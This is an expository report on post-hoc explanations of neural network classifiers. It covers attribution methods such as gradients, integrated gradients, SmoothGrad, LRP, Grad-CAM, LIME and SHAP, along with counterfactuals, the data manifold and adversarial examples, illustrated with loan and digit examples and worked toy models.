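# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks: closeness to the data, adversarial perturbation, and when explanations mislead

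## What is a post-hoc explanation, and which inputs does it rely on?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained neural network gave a particular output. Engineers compute it after training, without changing the network. Neural networks now help to read X-rays and decide loan applications, but no person can tell why a network made a decision by reading its many numerical parameters. An engineer may want an explanation to find faults in the network, and a refused applicant may want one to contest the refusal or learn what to change.

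A post-hoc explanation method has to run the network on some inputs, and these may not resemble the network's training data. Much of the doubt about such explanations arises because the response to an unfamiliar input may reflect something the network learned from the data, or may be an accident of training.

### Classifiers and two families of explanation

A classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers called features, and returns $C$ scores, one for each class. The prediction is the class with the highest score. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives two examples that we use throughout. In the first, a postal service uses a network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so $d = 784$ and $C = 10$. In the second, a model accepts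 or refuses loan applications from a bank's online portal, using the applicant's age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets.

The gradient of the score $f_c$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$. Each entry is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes when feature $i$ increases slightly while the other features stay fixed. In a linear model these rates are the model's own parameters and are the same at every input, so a person can read each feature's role directly from them. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, count linear models and decision trees as inherently interpretable for similar reasons. In a deep network the gradient varies from input to input, and people use post-hoc methods instead.

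Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on any model. According to *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), however, they introduce a new source of error, since the explanation can be wrong even where the model is right. This does not settle the choice in favour of interpretable models, because claims of inherent interpretability must also be verified, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is the attention mechanism, a network component that weights the parts of a text, which many researchers took to be self-explanatory until later studies cast doubt on it.

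This report covers two families of post-hoc explanation. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. For a digit, the map is a heat map of 784 values laid over the image, and for the loan it is a list of five numbers. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the model classifies differently. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have accepted her with €5,000 more salary a year and one fewer open loan. For an image of a six, the counterfactual might be a similar image with a different stroke at the lower left, which the network classifies as a five.

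### Three kinds of explanation point

An explanation point is any input that an explanation relies on. The most obvious one is the input being explained, such as the refused application or the image of the six. It usually comes from the world but may not look like the training data, as when a parcel label has a coffee stain.

Many methods also query the model at inputs they construct. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to copies of an image and averages the attribution maps over the copies. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the image being explained. Other methods mask some pixels, or replace the applicant's salary with the population average, and record how the score changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because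 each depends on choices made in advance, such as what the absence of a feature means and which neighbourhood of the input counts as local. Those choices largely determine where the method queries the model.

The last kind of input is the one returned as the explanation, such as the application with the higher salary and one loan fewer. An applicant sees this counterfactual and may spend a year acting on it, whereas she never sees the noisy copies or masked inputs used to compute an attribution map.

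### The data manifold

Most points in the 784-dimensional space of digit images are not digits. Grey values picked at random look something like television static. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). If this surface has $k$ dimensions, $k$ coordinates are enough to describe any small patch of it.

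At a point on the manifold, the tangent directions are those along which a small step stays on the surface to first order. The normal directions are at right angles to them and lead away from the data. There are $k$ independent tangent directions and $d-k$ normal ones, and $d-k$ can be much larger than $k$. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses generated digit images that lie on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space, which leaves 1,014 normal directions. Making a digit slightly bolder moves the image roughly along a tangent direction, while scattering faint dots over the background moves it mostly along a normal one.

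An example with two features shows why this matters. Suppose all real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, with $x_1$ between −3 and 3, and the correct class is positive exactly when $x_1 > 0$. The line is the data manifold, $(1,0)$ is its tangent direction and $(0,1)$ is its normal direction. Two models predict "positive" when their score is above zero. Model A's score is $x_1$, and model B's score is $x_1 + 10x_2$.

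| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the data line | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), on the data line | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.2), just off the line | 1 | −1 |

The models agree on every possible data point, so no training or test example can distinguish them, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$. An attribution map made from B's gradient would rank $x_2$ far above $x_1$, although $x_2$ never varies in the data. This happens even though the method evaluates the gradient at a real data point. Closeness to the data therefore depends on the directions in which a method probes the model as well as the points at which it does so.

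Training does little to prevent a network from looking like B. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) argues that the training objective essentially does not constrain what the network does outside the region that the data occupy. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that, for one class of small networks, training on data that lie entirely in a flat subspace leaves a large gradient at right angles to that subspace. This gradient grows as the dimension of the subspace shrinks.

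The manifold itself remains an assumption, and according to *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely than mathematicians do. Fitting a surface to the data cannot prove that they lie on a manifold. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, gives a procedure that can certify, under stated conditions, that a smooth manifold lies close to the data, but stresses that this does not make the set they come from a manifold. For images, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes experiments by Brown and colleagues which suggest that the classes of common datasets occupy separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. If so, every continuous path from an image of a six to an image of a five crosses a gap that contains no data. For token embeddings, the vectors by which language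 models represent pieces of words, the statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject a smooth structure. It is probably safest to treat "on the manifold" as an idealised way of saying "close to real data".

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's output changes although the correct answer does not. Freiesleben's loan applicant could produce one by declaring two more pets than she has. The model would then accept her, although her ability to repay has not changed. In the digit example, a few random dots around a zero can lead the network to classify it as a five. In the two-feature case, (1, −0.2) is an adversarial example for model B if the correct class depends on $x_1$ alone even off the line. The condition is needed because, as Freiesleben notes, some inputs are so unrealistic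 or disputed that they have no correct label.

A search for a nearby input that the model classifies differently can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the two as formally equivalent. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes them because people want different things from them. According to Freiesleben, the main difference is that the model must misclassify an adversarial example, while it may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly.

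Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied how adversarial examples relate to the manifold. They generated images of the letters "A" to "J" from 1,000 fonts, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked a classifier in the usual way, by searching for small pixel changes that altered its prediction, and found the closest point on the manifold to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original test image, which suggests that the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles, like the step from (1, 0) to (1, −0.2). When the researchers restricted the search to the manifold, they found adversarial examples there too, but with considerably more effort.

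### Two demands on explanation points

One requirement is that the inputs an explanation relies on be representative of the data. Training does not fix the model's behaviour away from the data, so its scores there may tell us little about how it treats real cases. If the explanation returns an unrealistic input to the user, the user may also be unable to act on it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, imagine a bank customer who is told that she would need a negative income to get credit. The model may well accept an application with that income, but no one could honestly submit one.

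The other requirement is that an explanation point's effect should not depend on an adversarial perturbation. The nearest point to (1, 0) where model B's prediction changes is just beyond (0.99, −0.10), about 0.1 away. This point would be nearly useless as a counterfactual because it changes the model's output but not the correct answer, so it gives no information about what actually separates the two classes. An applicant who followed such advice would be gaming the bank's model.

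A serious objection to this demand is that model B really does depend almost entirely on $x_2$, and an explanation that leaves this out hides a weakness that an engineer would want to know about. Work by Ilyas and colleagues, which Freiesleben summarises, strengthens the objection. They argue that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If they are right, some of what looks like a quirk helps the model get its right answers. Whether an explanation can avoid adversarial effects and still be true to the model is therefore an open question, and the answer may depend on who wants the explanation.

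Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the other. The on-manifold examples that Stutz and colleagues found are both representative and adversarial. A third model, with the score $x_1 - 0.1$, is a simpler case. A step along the data line from (0.15, 0) to (0.05, 0) flips its prediction from positive to negative, although both points are ordinary data and both are in truth positive. Laugel and colleagues produced something similar with measurements of iris flowers. They deliberately chose a training setting that made their classifier create small regions containing no training examples, and such regions can lie right beside real data. Of the resulting counterfactuals, 17.8% could not be connected, through inputs of the same predicted class, to any correctly classified training example of that class.

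A point can also be far from the data without being adversarial. If the input (1, 0) is scaled up to (1000, 0), models A and B both return an enormous positive score. The change is large and the prediction is not obviously wrong, but the input is unlike anything in either model's training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied ReLU networks, a common type that is piecewise linear. They proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input drives such a network's confidence in some class towards 100%. They call adversarial examples a "related but different problem". Their theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits. Images can still be far from the data without being adversarial. The all-black baseline is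 one example, since it is not a digit and differs from one by far more than a small perturbation.

### Faithful, plausible and robust

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. An attribution map is plausible if it fits what people expect. For model B, a map that gives all the weight to $x_1$ is plausible and describes B correctly along the data line, but it is unfaithful as an account of how B responds to changes in its inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful especially dangerous, for example when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that such explanations may deceive their users.

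Asking people whether an explanation looks right or helps them does not measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasons. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

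"Plausible" means something different for a counterfactual, which is plausible if the returned input is likely under the data distribution of its new class. An application with a negative salary is implausible in this sense, even if it accurately shows what the model would accept.

The word "robust" is similarly ambiguous. A model is robust if small changes to the input leave its output nearly unchanged, and an explanation is robust if they leave the explanation nearly unchanged. Model B is not robust at (1, 0), where a tiny step flips its prediction, but its explanation is robust because its gradient is $(1,10)$ everywhere, so the attribution map never changes. The reverse also happens. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that some perturbations greatly change an explanation without changing the prediction.

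Robustness is not always a merit in an explanation. Laugel and colleagues point out that a method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, however wrong it was. They also note that two neighbouring inputs may have different explanations because they lie near different parts of the model's decision boundary. A counterfactual is robust if it keeps its new class after a small change, either to the counterfactual itself, as when the applicant's raise comes to €4,900 instead of €5,000, or to the model, as when the bank retrains it before she applies again.

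## How do saliency and attribution methods compute their scores?

Attribution methods differ in which inputs they query the model on and how they turn its responses into scores. These choices matter a lot in practice. Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical feature rankings.

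In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that this is by convention the score before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so it measures the evidence for that class less directly than the score does.

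### The gradient at the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the reading of a linear model's weights over to deep networks. Close to a particular image $x_0$, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network by a linear function:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0).$$

The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the score of pixel $i$ is

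$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\right|.$$

For a colour image, each pixel's score is the largest of its three absolute derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. The method runs the network only on $x_0$, then does a single backward pass, which computes gradients as in training but continues to the input. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot, not that the pixel raised the class score.

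Simonyan and colleagues used these gradient maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. They trained the network only on image labels, without object locations, and had a localization error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which used location data. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but this does not establish that each pixel's score is right.

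Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Gradient times input also queries the model only at the input. Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.02 to its score for every €1,000 of salary. With salary measured in thousands of euros, the gradient at €40,000 is 0.02 and gradient times input is 0.8, which is the salary's contribution to the score. In a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the score. They also do so in a network of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, if the network has no bias terms (constants added inside the network). Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, and differentiating this identity gives $f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Most networks have bias terms, and their products usually don't add up to the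 score.

Because of the multiplication, any pixel with a value of 0 gets a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format encodes black as 0, every pixel of the ball scores 0, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A model with one feature shows a more basic difficulty. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider

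$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The output equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. The score from a bank's model might depend on salary in this way, rising with every euro up to some level and then staying constant. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet the output is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, and no other feature could account for the difference.

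This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so the slope at the input no longer reflects it. The score of 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change in $x$, and is misleading only to someone who wants to know why the output is 1 rather than 0.

Integrated gradients addresses this question by comparing the input with a baseline $x'$. It multiplies the average gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ by the distance that each feature has moved:

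$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

With a baseline of 0, the line runs through the points $2t$. The slope of $f$ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. With a baseline of 1, the whole line lies on the flat part and the score is 0. A baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.

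None of these answers is an error. The scores always satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property called completeness. It holds because, by the chain rule, the sum of the integrands is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line. The score from baseline 1 is 0 because the outputs at 1 and 2 are the same. An integrated-gradients map thus explains the difference between two outputs, and a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which difference it explains.

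In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more points if they do not. This check cannot detect an unsuitable baseline.

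### Choosing a baseline

The baseline represents the absence of the features, and it is often unclear what absence should mean. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all the credit because $x_1$ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. They add that a low score is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly perturb a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. The picture would then meet the requirement only because of an adversarial perturbation, and the attributions could contain artefacts of that perturbation. They therefore also want the baseline to carry no signal, and for images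 they suggest an all-black one.

Black has its own problem, since the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is 0 wherever the image is black. For white digits on a black background, the empty left side of a three is part of what distinguishes it from an eight, but a black baseline guarantees that those pixels get no credit. Sarpong and Commey review several alternatives. The average training image is one, but for large collections of photographs it is a uniform grey. A blurred copy of the input is another. Expected gradients avoids a single choice by drawing baselines at random from the training data and averaging:

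$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\right],$$

where $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The baselines are then real examples. The points between them and the input generally are not, because halfway along the line from a five to a three lies a faint superposition of both digits.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero word vectors, which does not correspond to any valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument does not establish whether a network responds sensibly to a sequence of such vectors.

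### Integration paths that follow the data

Nothing in the idea of integrated gradients requires a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, one can define

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The scores still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, since the total depends only on the endpoints, but the path determines how that total is divided among the features.

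The usual argument for the straight line is mathematical. Sundararajan and colleagues set out to show that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and value. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the result with four sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. These results don't imply that the straight line passes through realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that a line from an all-zero baseline may begin well outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients that the method adds up.

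Several variants change the path. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so every intermediate image is blurred rather than dimmed. Guided integrated gradients adapts the path to the model's gradients as it goes, but loses the symmetry property. Other variants use generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling the data. Such a model typically represents each image by a short code, so the path can run from the baseline's code to the input's, with the model decoding each step into an image. If the decoded endpoints differ from the actual baseline and input, the scores add up to the wrong total.

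Keeping the path on the data manifold removes one source of error, but the scores can still depend on how the model behaves off the manifold. Suppose all data lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ then agree on every data point, but along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$. The formula splits each step along the diagonal into a horizontal and a vertical part, and each partial derivative measures the effect of moving off the diagonal. Any method that assigns separate scores to features that always vary together has this problem.

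### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of images usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They changed an image gradually, by a total amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially.

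SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations over $n$ copies of the input with Gaussian noise:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{SG}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues obtained good results with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. As the number of copies grows, the average converges to the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at $x$ is the mean output of $f$ over noisy versions of $x$. This is no longer true when absolute values are taken before averaging, as in some versions of the method.

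In the saturation example, SmoothGrad gives a non-zero score only if some noisy copies of the input land on the sloping part of the function. At $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2.3% of the copies fall below 1, so the expected score is 0.023. With $\sigma = 1$, it is 0.16. Adding more noise makes the score reflect a wider range of the function, but also makes it less specific to the model's behavior near $x$.

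The way SmoothGrad makes its noisy copies almost guarantees that they lie off the data manifold. In the digits generated by Bordt and colleagues, only 10 of 1,024 directions are tangent to the manifold, so on average about 1% of the squared length of the noise lies along it. Some copies also have pixel values outside the permitted range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

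Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye on 200 random images because they had no correct maps to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the raw gradient might reflect how the network decides. A smoother map looks more plausible, but it may be less faithful to the original model than the raw gradient.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods run the model only on the original input but alter the calculation that carries the output back to the features.

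Guided backpropagation changes what happens at ReLU units. The ordinary gradient passes back through a unit only if the unit's input was positive in the forward run. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, instead passes the backward signal on only if that signal is itself positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. If $z$ is the unit's input and $s$ the signal arriving from above, the unit passes on

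$$s \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[s > 0].$$

The pixels that remain are those with a chain of positive influence on the score, and the maps are often strikingly sharp.

The result of guided backpropagation is no longer a derivative, and it can depend on how an engineer wrote the network. For example, the saturation function has a gradient of 1 at $x = 0.5$. In the network $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, the backward signal reaching the ReLU unit is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and returns 0. But the network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ has the same output at every $x$, and there guided backpropagation returns 1. The method therefore lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which seems a reasonable requirement for explaining what a model computes.

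Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and treats it as a quantity to share out. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed to it in the forward run. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight into neuron $k$, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

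where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by values near zero. The scores of the input features then add up to roughly the output, apart from what the bias terms and $\epsilon$ absorb.

Other rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) analyses the $\alpha\beta$-rule, which multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 2. The basic rule assigns them 3 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ they get 2 and 0, and with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ they get 4 and −2. Each pair adds up to 2, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the basic rule with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives the same scores as gradient times input. The basic rule also fails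 on the saturation example at $x = 2$, where $x$ gets 0 because the hidden unit is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from a bias term.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network computes feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position. Let $A^k_{pq}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(p,q)$ in the last convolutional layer, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over that map, and then adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

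$$c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{pq}}, \qquad L_{pq} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k c_k A^k_{pq}\Big).$$

When enlarged to the size of the image, $L$ shows which regions contained patterns that support the class, but it does not divide the score among pixels. Averaging the gradients can lose information. If the gradient of a feature map is +1 at one position and −1 at another, the average is 0 and the map contributes nothing to $L$, even if the pattern was present only at the position where it raised the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation position by position.

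### Backward rules for transformers

A transformer divides a text or image into pieces called tokens and updates each one with a weighted sum of information from the others. The weights in this sum, called attention weights, also depend on the input, so a token can influence the output through the information it supplies or by changing how much weight other tokens receive. Simple LRP rules fail to conserve relevance in this attention step and in the normalisation steps that rescale each token by its own mean and variance.

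Sarpong and Commey searched the literature only up to the end of 2024, with one later exception, and the rules for transformers have developed since then. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, several methods hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their values for the input, and send relevance back only through the information the tokens supply. DAVE, a 2026 method for images, is one of them. Holding these values fixed makes the arithmetic work, but the resulting map explains the output without explaining why the network attended where it did. AttnLRP, from 2024, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

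*Playing the Network Backward* takes the fixed-weight approach and describes the backward pass as a game in which two players, one for positive and one for negative influence, choose a route through the network. The ordinary gradient and the $\alpha\beta$-rule correspond to particular equilibria of such games, and changing the players' preferences produces new rules. In tests on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, one of these rules placed more of its attribution on the labelled object than any competing method. Using the full gradient through the attention blocks instead lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

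Localisation is a limited measure of success, however, because a network may rely on an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network's score for "cabbage butterfly" depended partly on the leaf the insect sat on. A map that highlighted the leaf would have been faithful to the network but scored lower for localisation.

### Replacing features: LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods use only the model's outputs on inputs with some features replaced, so they need no gradients. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one patch of the image at a time and scores the patch by the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without patch}})$. At $x = 2$ in the saturation example, replacing the feature with 0 gives a score of $1 - 0 = 1$.

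LIME replaces many features at once. It draws random masks $z$, lists of zeros and ones, and for each mask builds an input $x_z$ that keeps the features marked 1 and replaces the others with reference values. It then fits a simple function $g$, usually a linear one with few non-zero coefficients, to the model's outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masks that leave more of the input intact, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated functions. Each coefficient of $g$ is the score for one feature. It estimates how much the output changes when that feature has its original value rather than the replacement, across many combinations of the other features.

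SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$, the value function, be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

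The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds when the features become known one by one in random order.

In an invented example, a loan model has two features, salary and the number of open loans. Its score is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only salary, 0.3 with only the number of loans, and 0.9 with both. Salary adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The number of loans adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

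Shapley proved that, for a fixed value function, the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the full difference among the players, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to players who never add anything, and makes a player's share in a sum of games equal the sum of their shares in the separate games. The theorem does not determine the value function. Choosing one requires deciding what the model's output is when some features are unknown, which is the harder problem.

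An exact calculation needs the value of every subset. That means 32 subsets for the five features of the loan application, but $2^{784}$ for the pixels of a digit, and above about 20 features it is generally out of reach. KernelSHAP samples masks instead and fits a linear function by least squares, as LIME does, but without the penalty and with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

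where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. With five features, a mask that keeps one or four of them has weight 0.2, and a mask that keeps two or three has weight 0.067. Given all possible masks, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For decision trees, a special algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. For $f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 when only one feature changes from its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also suspected that mixtures of input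 and baseline might differ enough from the training data to produce artefacts.

### Fitting a simple function near the input

Many of these methods turn out to do the same kind of thing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight of them fit a linear function $g$ to the model near the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

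The random variable $\xi$ generates the inputs around $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ at those inputs. The methods differ in their choice of $\xi$ and $\ell$.

| Method | Inputs around $x$ | What $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x$ plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant for continuous inputs) | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
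| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | $x$ times a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | $x$ times a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| LIME | $x$ with random features set to 0, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with random features set to 0, weighted by the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | $x$ with features switched on or off one at a time | outputs |

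Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit this description. They may still be useful, but we have no comparable statement of what their scores approximate.

Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose that no linear function matches the model everywhere, and let $D$ be the largest error of the best linear approximation. Then for every explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its error is at least $D$. In the saturation example, the constant function 1 describes the model perfectly near $x = 2$ but is wrong by 1 at $x = 0$. Two methods can therefore disagree while each is accurate in its own neighbourhood, and it makes little sense to ask which method is best without specifying which inputs the explanation should cover.

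They tested this on 100 cases from a life expectancy dataset, using a network with three hidden layers. They altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when those features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. A method's score on this kind of benchmark therefore depends largely on how closely its neighbourhood resembles the one the benchmark uses.

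To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that if a model is as simple as the explanation, the explanation should recover it exactly. For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $w$. The other five methods return $w_i x_i for each feature, so they fail this test. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary features.

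The recommendation for continuous features is probably too strong. As Smilkov and colleagues observe, the product $w_i x_i$ is a good answer for someone who wants to know what each feature contributed to the score, such as an auditor reviewing an applicant's score. The test favours the weights because it is based on the assumption that an explanation should predict the effect of changing the input. The weight is therefore useful to an applicant who wants to know how a raise would affect her score.

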